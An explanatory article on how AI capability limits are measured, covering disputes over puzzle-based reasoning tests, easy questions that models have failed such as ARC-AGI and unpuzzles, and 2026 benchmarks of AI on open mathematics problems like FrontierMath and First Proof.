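One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg when needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The models made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A single illegal move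 in the final list counted as failure.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, it came at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of basic limits in how such models reason.

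*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the test was at fault. Its objection to River Crossing was decisive. The Apple team had given the models a score of zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution.

Lawsen also argued that output limits explained the Tower of Hanoi results. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen attributed that collapse to models deliberately cutting their answers short, and quoted one model's output: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few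 trials for a firm result.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. They pointed out that on eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. The Apple team has the better argument here, because stopping early to save space would leave a list unfinished but wouldn't put an illegal move near the beginning.

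The program test shows something narrower than Lawsen claimed, because the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model can write it down without being able to work through 255 moves itself. That fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that giving models the procedure didn't help. It also suggests that the models failed at carrying out the procedure. Whether that matters depends on the use, since a model with access to a computer could run its program. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, much as a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration.

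Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will complete a five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) almost never. Its first mistake will come at about move 100 on average, roughly where the Apple team found it with ten disks. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because one model made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with 12.

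Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable model, still collapsed at temperature zero, and did so earlier than at the normal setting. On a block-stacking puzzle with four blocks, it collapsed at temperature zero but solved 44.1% of its attempts at the normal setting. A tester who used only temperature zero would have reported four blocks as a firm limit.

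### Later puzzle tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble with the 11-move puzzle in which three pairs cross using a two-person boat. The Apple team's models had collapsed on that puzzle, so the failure was not common to all reasoning models.

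Gemini also solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, in 197 crossings. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few safe moves. A tester who ranked these puzzles by number of pairs would have misidentified the simplest failure, even with a perfect answer key.

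For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, so that no answer came near the output limit. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to have trouble at four disks and often moved disks back and forth without end. A more elaborate set-up isn't always better, so a tester should also try simple ones before reporting a failure.

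*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six models on nine puzzles and used a program to check every answer. It separated two kinds of failure that the Apple team had counted together. A "fail" was a complete answer that broke a rule, while a "collapse" meant that the model gave no complete, readable answer within the budget.

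All six models did well on the easiest levels of most puzzles and badly on the hardest, but they began to fail at very different levels. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and almost never collapsed, while Kimi K2 Thinking collapsed in nearly half of them. On satisfiability puzzles, most models struggled from the third level, while GPT-5 Pro still answered correctly at the sixth. No model was best at everything. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube level, though it often collapsed on other puzzles.

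The new checks didn't remove every doubt. Utsho and colleagues kept the same token budget as puzzles got harder, so the budget may again explain some of the collapses. They also counted any formatting slip as a failure. This could matter in Sudoku, where only two of the six models solved even the easiest level. The answer had to be a string of 81 characters, so a model that worked out the grid correctly but dropped a character would fail. The checking was also too lenient in a puzzle about jumping checkers. The rules allow a jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the published checking procedure accepts a jump over any piece.

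Utsho and colleagues' definition of collapse is also a problem. They place a model's threshold where accuracy falls most steeply, but every falling curve has a steepest point, even the smooth curve of item response theory. Finding such a threshold doesn't show that the fall was sudden, and five or six levels per puzzle are few for distinguishing a sudden drop from a gradual one. The study is better evidence that models get worse as puzzles grow than that their accuracy collapses suddenly.

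### Reporting a failure

Zhang and colleagues define a capability boundary as the separation between solved and unsolved questions "under a fixed evaluation setup". If the boundary depends on the set-up, a claim that a system can't do something has to describe it. A useful report would state:

- How the tester checked the answer key. Someone should solve the question independently, or at least confirm that it has a solution. When several models give the same "wrong" answer, the key deserves a second look.
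- How many times the system attempted the question, and how often it succeeded. For a simple question, two or three repeats will expose most chance failures. A claim that success is very rare needs a hundred or more.
- The budget, and what happens when it runs out. FrontierMath now allows a million tokens per problem, makes the model answer in its next message once it has used 660,000, and gives no credit if it never submits an answer.
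- Which tools the system had. Multiplication with a calculator and multiplication without one are different tests.
- The exact model, its settings and the date. Epoch AI had meant to run GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting in the 2025 study, but a software bug meant that it ran at "medium".

The ten FrontierMath problems meet all of these conditions except a reliable answer key. In October 2025, GPT-5 failed each problem 132 times at medium reasoning, with a million tokens and no web search. But Epoch AI hadn't yet corrected the benchmark, so the answer key may have contained errors.

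## Questions people find easy and models have failed

Test-writers have built several collections of questions that most people can answer but leading models got wrong. Newer models have since beaten the best-known one, ARC-AGI. The collections differ in how strong the evidence is that people find the questions easy, and in how much the models' mistakes reveal about why they failed.

### Word problems

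In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models one of the shortest of these questions: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

They wrote four versions with different numbers, none above 7, and gave each version to GPT-4 60 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Changing the instructions made little difference. A person who can solve one version can solve them all, but a tester who tried only one version on GPT-4 could have concluded that it could solve the problem or that it couldn't, depending on the version.

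Control questions helped narrow down the cause. Models could say how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls are in the family. The last question has the same answer as the original, *M* + 1. So the models could read the text, add the numbers and follow basic family relations, but they often failed to count Alice among her brother's sisters.

Asking a model several times and taking its most common answer didn't help, because on the versions it usually got wrong, its most common answer was wrong. Models also gave confident, plausible explanations for their wrong answers and often failed to correct those answers when asked to check.

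These results are out of date, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the strongest models of early 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues found that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still gave uneven results on versions of the problem. Those models are also long out of date.

SimpleBench is a broader collection of trick questions and situations that require a sense of space, time or social cues. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17% on average. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average of those runs.

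SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions. Even if that figure is accurate, people miss about one question in six, or around 35 of the 213. A model that misses a question that people also miss hasn't failed an easy one. To find the simplest failure, a tester would need to know how people did on each question.

### Familiar puzzles with a change

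In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all end up matching. When each count is divided by 3, the remainders are 1, 0 and 2. A meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which lowers every remainder by 1, except that 0 becomes 2. The three remainders are therefore always different. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts would have to be 0, and those two would have the same remainder.

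If the 13 is changed to 15, the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 "unpuzzles" like this one, each a famous puzzle with a small change that makes the answer obvious. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on the hard originals but poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated reasoning that fitted only the original.

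Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so the models could do at least some of the reasoning, and the familiar wording had interfered with it. A person who knew the chameleon puzzle well and read too quickly might make the same mistake.

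*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules of a football shootout without making the counting harder. A model is given commentary on the shootout, in which each team takes five shots, and has to identify the winner. In one version a team scores by missing the net, in another the lowest score wins, and in a third the players shoot a net into a ball.

Fourteen models answered 100 questions under each set of rules. The two reasoning models, both from 2025, got everything right, and the others averaged around 90%. So the test was already too easy for good models before it came out.

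The weaker models' mistakes are hard to interpret because the instructions are contradictory. Each player is supposed to shoot five times, but a player can shoot only once in a match. Albright and colleagues also report that models did worse after seeing three solved examples. But the questions in that test came from the half that models had found hardest, so scores would probably have fallen even if the examples had no effect.

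Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, is the most recent of these collections. Kelly and colleagues started with mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of similar kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd to an ordinary reader. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them.

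Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, but the strongest models came close to passing. The top five got at least one right answer in every group of four related questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

### How ARC-AGI works

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. He was concerned that a developer can produce skill at almost any single task by training a system on enough examples. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to learn anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and designed puzzles that each teach a small skill and then test it.

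A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, R is red, B is blue, # is grey and a dot is an empty square:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

. . . . .        . B . . .        . . . . B
R . . # .        . . . . .        R . # . .
. . . . .        . # . . .        . . . . #

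becomes          becomes          becomes ?

. . . . .        . B . . .
R R R # .        . B . . .
. . . . .        . # . . .
```

A coloured square extends in a straight line until it reaches a grey one. In the test grid, red therefore fills one square to its right and blue fills one square below it. Most people can see this quickly, even if they haven't met the rule before. Other puzzles have different rules, so a solver can't rely on memorising this one.

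ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since released two harder versions. The table's human results come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and Scientific American, its launch dates from ARC Prize's *Blog*, and its recent AI scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Launched | What it tests | Human results | Earlier AI score | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
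| 1 | 2019 | Working out a rule from examples | Two people scored 97% and 98% | Almost no progress before 2024 | 98.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | More complicated rules on larger grids | Average of 66%; at least two people solved each puzzle | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Learning a game without instructions | People can solve every game | 7.8% in July 2026 | 100% |

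Models made little progress on Version 1 for about five years, until OpenAI's reasoning models began to improve on it in 2024. The top score in ARC Prize's table is now 98.5%, shared by ten entries. If models failed at random, their scores would vary more, so the missing 1.5% may come from the same one or two puzzles. Those puzzles would be worth checking for a faulty answer.

A version 1 puzzle can take a person about five seconds, and a version 2 puzzle a minute or two. GPT-4 scored near zero on version 2, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. A system from the company Poetiq reached 54% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% three months later. GPT-6.2 now has the best score, 95.8%.

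Version 3 replaces the grids with simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In 2025, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American that no AI had beaten even one level in internal tests. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, just over five months after Version 3 launched.

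### How much the set-up matters

The 99.9% depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

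Other models show similar gaps. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower than Astra with an adapter (97.7%) but higher without one (81.2%).

Some earlier failures on version 3 were probably failures of memory as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history, the model solved all six levels. People playing these games remember what they have tried, so these settings give a fairer comparison with people. The official harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it runs them all in the same way.

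Costs have changed as quickly as scores. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle on version 1. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer parallel attempts. On version 3, Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in total. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because Astra needed fewer moves.

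The public contest has a much smaller budget. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 in computing costs for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In the results released on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen's system won the version 2 contest with 91.25%. Faisal reports that all the winning systems can run offline.

These scores are weaker evidence of efficient learning than they look. The 2025 winners reached 24% by training their systems on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, the kind of practice Chollet wanted to exclude. Poetiq's system has a model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix its errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports the objection that such a method may not transfer to anything else. Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is general.

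Astra's result on version 3 is harder to explain away. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand as it worked. This shows efficient learning within a game, but the action count leaves out Astra's vast prior training. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

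### Chollet's criterion

Under Chollet's criterion, artificial general intelligence has arrived when nobody can think of a task that is easy for people but hard for AI. Kamradt told Scientific American that AI isn't general as long as someone can still find such a task. Whether the criterion is met depends on who counts as "people", which tasks are allowed and how hard anyone has looked.

As a group, people solved every version 2 puzzle, but the average person scored 66%. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the final set contains only those that at least two of them solved. If everyone had an independent 66% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two out of ten people would solve it 99.96% of the time. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, about 30 points above the average person but below the group's 100%. A fair comparison with the group would pool ten different models and count a puzzle as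 solved when at least two of them got it right.

If physical tasks count, examples are easy to find, since a chatbot can't tie a shoelace. Good examples that fit on a screen have become much harder to find. Some tasks are easy only because of how human senses work. Most people can say at once which of two patches looks brighter in an optical illusion, while a system that measured the patches would give the "wrong" answer. A very capable mind unlike ours might keep failing such questions, so choosing questions because people find them easy partly tests how closely AI resembles people.

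Whether a question counts as hard for a model also depends on how often the model must get it right. If one success is enough, the top five models can succeed on every group of questions in Humanity's First Exam. If a model must be right every time, even the best one fails on 7.6% of the groups. People make careless mistakes too, so the stricter standard is fair only if they also have to answer repeatedly.

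The biggest problem is that failing to find a task doesn't prove that none exists. ARC Prize plans to launch version 4 in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. If nobody else had any examples in the meantime, the criterion would imply that general intelligence arrived in autumn 2026 and disappeared when ARC Prize published the new test, even if the models hadn't changed. Version 4 may also fit the criterion poorly if ordinary people find it hard to come up with new ideas.

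A single good counterexample is much more informative. It proves that the system lacks something most people have, provided the task doesn't depend on a human body or senses.

### Why models fail easy questions

Malek and colleagues' question about football fans is good evidence that models fail some easy questions because they have memorised the original versions. Another proposed cause is that models process text as tokens instead of individual letters, which could explain why older models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

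Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often a single letter appeared in a short paragraph. Even with five attempts per question, GPT-4o succeeded on only 15% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 5%. OpenAI's o1 succeeded on all of them, although it also reads text as tokens. Tokens make letters harder to count, but a model can learn to count them anyway. Tokens also can't explain the mistakes about Alice's family, since the same models handled almost identical sentences in the control questions.

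A third cause is that easy questions can be rare in the training data. Bhatia demonstrates this with the small model for the 15 puzzle, trained to imitate a conventional algorithm's solutions to a million randomly generated starting boards. On 3,000 new boards, the model made exactly the algorithm's moves 2,996 times. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed two, so it solved 99.9% overall. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

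Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few unnecessary moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. The model had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Random boards are almost never that easy. Most take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million takes 20 or fewer. A set of a million random boards therefore has about a 72% chance of containing none that can be solved in 20 moves or fewer.

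Still, the model had seen nearly solved boards in training, because every solution passes through one just before the end. Those boards nearly always came after a long series of moves, and the model had almost certainly never started from one. Its ability to finish a puzzle apparently depended on how the puzzle began. A person who can solve a puzzle in 80 moves can also make the last move when someone else has made the first 79.

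This model failed a puzzle that needs no moves but solved many of those that need the most. Ranking puzzles by number of moves reflects how hard they are for people, for whom fewer moves means less work, whereas the model found familiar boards easy.

Bhatia's model was trained on only one kind of data, and large models are trained on far more varied text, so the result shows how thin data can cause such failures but not how often it does in large models. Still, the same explanation fits the unpuzzles well, since the internet has many copies of the famous chameleon puzzle and people have little reason to post the trivial one. It also helps explain why easy failures don't last long after people publicise them. A developer who knows a model fails on nearly solved boards can add some to the training data. That fixes the known failure, but the model may have similar ones that nobody has found.

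### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, long before language models, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

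The perception half of the paradox still has some support. Visual questions caused most of the mistakes on Humanity's First Exam. That share depends partly on how many questions had pictures, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this, because those games have simple graphics, which it could turn into symbols more easily than a photograph of a cluttered table.

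Movement is harder to test because a language model has no body. A tester has to connect it to a robot, and if the robot drops a cup, the fault may lie with the model, the camera or the grip. Tao said in October that AI did far worse on tasks that depend on the physical world. But AI can do some physical tasks, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities.

A lack of training data may explain the paradox better than evolution does. The internet contains a lot of mathematics and computer code, but very little about how hard to squeeze an egg. Driving also fits this explanation, because companies have recorded huge amounts of it. If the problem is mainly a lack of data, robots should improve quickly as they collect more. If physical skills are hard for another reason, more data will help less, and the simplest task AI fails could remain a household chore for a long time.

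## Unsolved problems as a test

A tester can also start with hard problems and look for the hardest one a system can solve. Benchmarks with answer keys no longer work well for this, because they can only include questions that somebody can already answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. This result showed that Astra could solve nearly all of the hardest problems Epoch AI had collected, but not how much harder a problem would have to be before Astra failed.

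Open problems have no such ceiling, and no known solution for a model to memorise. The tester needs a way to check answers and a list of problems fixed in advance, because otherwise people can point to whichever ones AI happened to solve. A solution also shows little about a problem's difficulty unless we know how much effort people had already put into it. A problem that 50 specialists have worked on is a better test than one that everybody forgot soon after Erdős posed it.

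Failure on an unsolved problem is harder to interpret than failure on an ordinary exam question, because the problem may have no answer in the form the tester requires.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In August 2026, Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were open. Bloom chose 68 of these for Epoch AI's benchmark, mainly on the condition that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. Mathematicians had worked on most of the benchmark problems over the past few decades, and Erdős had offered prizes for many, but there is no figure for the human effort spent on each.

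The 68 conjectures aren't fully independent. Three concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each value is a separate conjecture, so proving any one would settle all three. Another seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single insight might solve all seven, though they would find that surprising.

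Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

Astra solved two problems. Its solution to Problem 126 cost $247, and its solution to Problem 74 cost $218 and took 15 hours. Problem 74 is about colouring the points in a network so that no two points joined by a line have the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces are close enough, the network never needs more than three colours.

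Astra had a larger budget than Epoch AI intended. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

Two successes against none is weak evidence that Astra was better than the other models, because a model that fails all 68 conjectures could still have an average success rate of up to about 4%. But Epoch AI then ran Astra again, often with larger budgets, and these repeated attempts are more informative.

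| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, while the other four models had each failed both. That is much better evidence of a real difference than the scores of 3% and 0%.

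Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. For *n* = 4, the powers of two (1, 2, 4 and 8) work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2^*n*.

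The additional attempts were expensive. At $300 per attempt, the original run would cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, though some of that money went to re-solving the same problems.

Epoch AI also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. This puts Astra's average success rate on them at no more than about 2%. The limit is much looser for any particular conjecture, because each had only about three attempts. Even if Astra could solve a conjecture half the time, it would fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

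Twelve more of the conjectures were solved within two months. Epoch AI's benchmark page lists 17 as solved by 29 October, the date of its latest count. It separates solutions found in official benchmark runs from those found in Epoch AI's other attempts and those from outside. Many of the outside solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result in that release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

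The solutions came from different models with different budgets, and some may have involved people, so 17 of 68 isn't any one model's score. The count does show how quickly a list of failures can become outdated. In early September, someone could have cited up to five failed attempts on a conjecture as evidence that it was too hard for AI, and OpenAI might have published a proof five weeks later.

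The benchmark also becomes less useful as AI solves its problems. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. By late October, this exclusion could have left only 51 conjectures for a model trained on the latest mathematics.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI had launched a different test of unsolved problems in January 2026, with 14 problems. An ordinary program, called a verifier, can check each answer, so no Lean proof is required. One problem, added in February, was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

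This test has the most explicit record of human effort. In Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, contributors estimated that between two and 100 mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem. They also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of solving it, from one to four weeks for the easiest problems to three to ten years for the hardest. Many contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

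Verifiers are convenient but exclude most of mathematics, since most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. They can also be wrong. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions. One, which Epoch AI had rated a potential breakthrough, asked for a way to tell whether a knot comes undone if the string may pass through itself once. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so a perfect system might score only 60%.

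In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and gave up. GPT-5.4 Pro was then the first to solve one. One of the problem's authors had tried it several times since 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI later dropped the problem because it wasn't notable enough.

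By July the benchmark had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the budget as four runs per problem, each with a million tokens of output and access to Python, a command line and web search. Unlike FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark also includes solutions where it is unclear how much people contributed.

The best example is the problem of finding an equation of degree 23 whose solutions have exactly the symmetries in a collection called M23. Epoch AI had rated solving it a potential major advance, and a team working with AI did so in August. Epoch AI at first credited people, because one team member had said that the "boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". The next day, it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had found together. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for cases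 in which AI was essential but didn't work alone.

The new label is more accurate than forcing each solution into one of two categories, but these solutions still can't show what a model can do without help. The benchmark is also a less complete record of failures than it was, because Epoch AI stopped displaying unsuccessful attempts on its website in June.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, uses problems whose solutions people have found but not published. Each contributor supplies a proof that has never been online, so every problem is known to have a solution, and the contributor can say roughly how hard it was to find. Unlike unsolved problems, however, these can't test whether AI can solve problems that people haven't. The proofs also have to be short, which excludes most of the longest and hardest research.

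The first round, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers published ten problems, gave everyone a week and released the answers. They didn't control how much help the models received. *First Proof* (2026) says the list shouldn't yet count as a benchmark. OpenAI entered, and its *First Proof submissions* reports that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

The organisers ran the second round themselves, giving four systems 24 hours for ten problems, with no human input after the start (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty experts graded the 39 submitted solutions without knowing which system had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed, but none made much progress on a problem in metric geometry. The solutions tended to cover routine steps carefully and skip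 over the hard ones, a weakness that a quick reader might miss.

Scientific American covered the June results in Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The grade was out of date by October, when First Proof held its third round. The table compares the two entrants that took part in both rounds. ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, makes repeated calls to several companies' models and has them check each other's work. OpenAI entered a single model each time, GPT-5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October.

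| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| ProofCouncil: correct answers | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil: total cost | $3,200 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model: correct answers | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model: total cost | $117 | $36 |

The two-point improvement is approximate because the problems and the grading changed between rounds. October's comparison between the two systems is more reliable. ProofCouncil, which used Astra among other models, got two more answers right than Astra alone but cost 52 times as much.

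The October results in First Proof (2026) include an entry built on Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model. The entry cost about $2,000, and all its answers had major errors. That result didn't show that the problems were beyond AI, because each of the ten was solved by at least one system. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so even correct answers weren't always publishable.

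First Proof may already be too easy to find the limits of the best systems. If one system solves nine of the ten problems and others solve the tenth, the next round, in January 2027, will need harder problems. Open problems avoid this, but no contributor has a proof showing that they can be solved.

### The famous problems of 2026

The best-known successes happened outside these tests. The main ones between May and late November were:

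- 20 May: An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.
- 19 July: Levent Alpöge published a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found to the Jacobian conjecture, about when one can reverse a map made of polynomials.
- 1 August: OpenAI announced results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science, including several of Erdős's.
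- 11 August: Epoch AI recorded the solution to the M23 problem, by a team of people working with AI.
- 12 August: Epoch AI recorded the Hadamard matrix of order 668, found by three people and Claude.
- 8 September: OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- 6 October: OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including one of Hilbert's famous problems in a version for fractions.
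- 20 November: Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

Quanta Magazine reports that within days of the unit distance result, related techniques had solved other important problems.

### Five objections to announced successes

A list of successes like this proves that AI can solve some very hard problems, but not how often it succeeds or how much each success depended on people and money. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that most of the evidence has not "been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Tao objects that companies report their successes but not their failures, and that they often don't disclose the attempts and computing power behind a result, the help people gave, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that announcements don't compare different models on the same problems.

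The ten results of 1 August show why unreported failures matter. OpenAI said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had failed on 90, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 on average, counting the failures.

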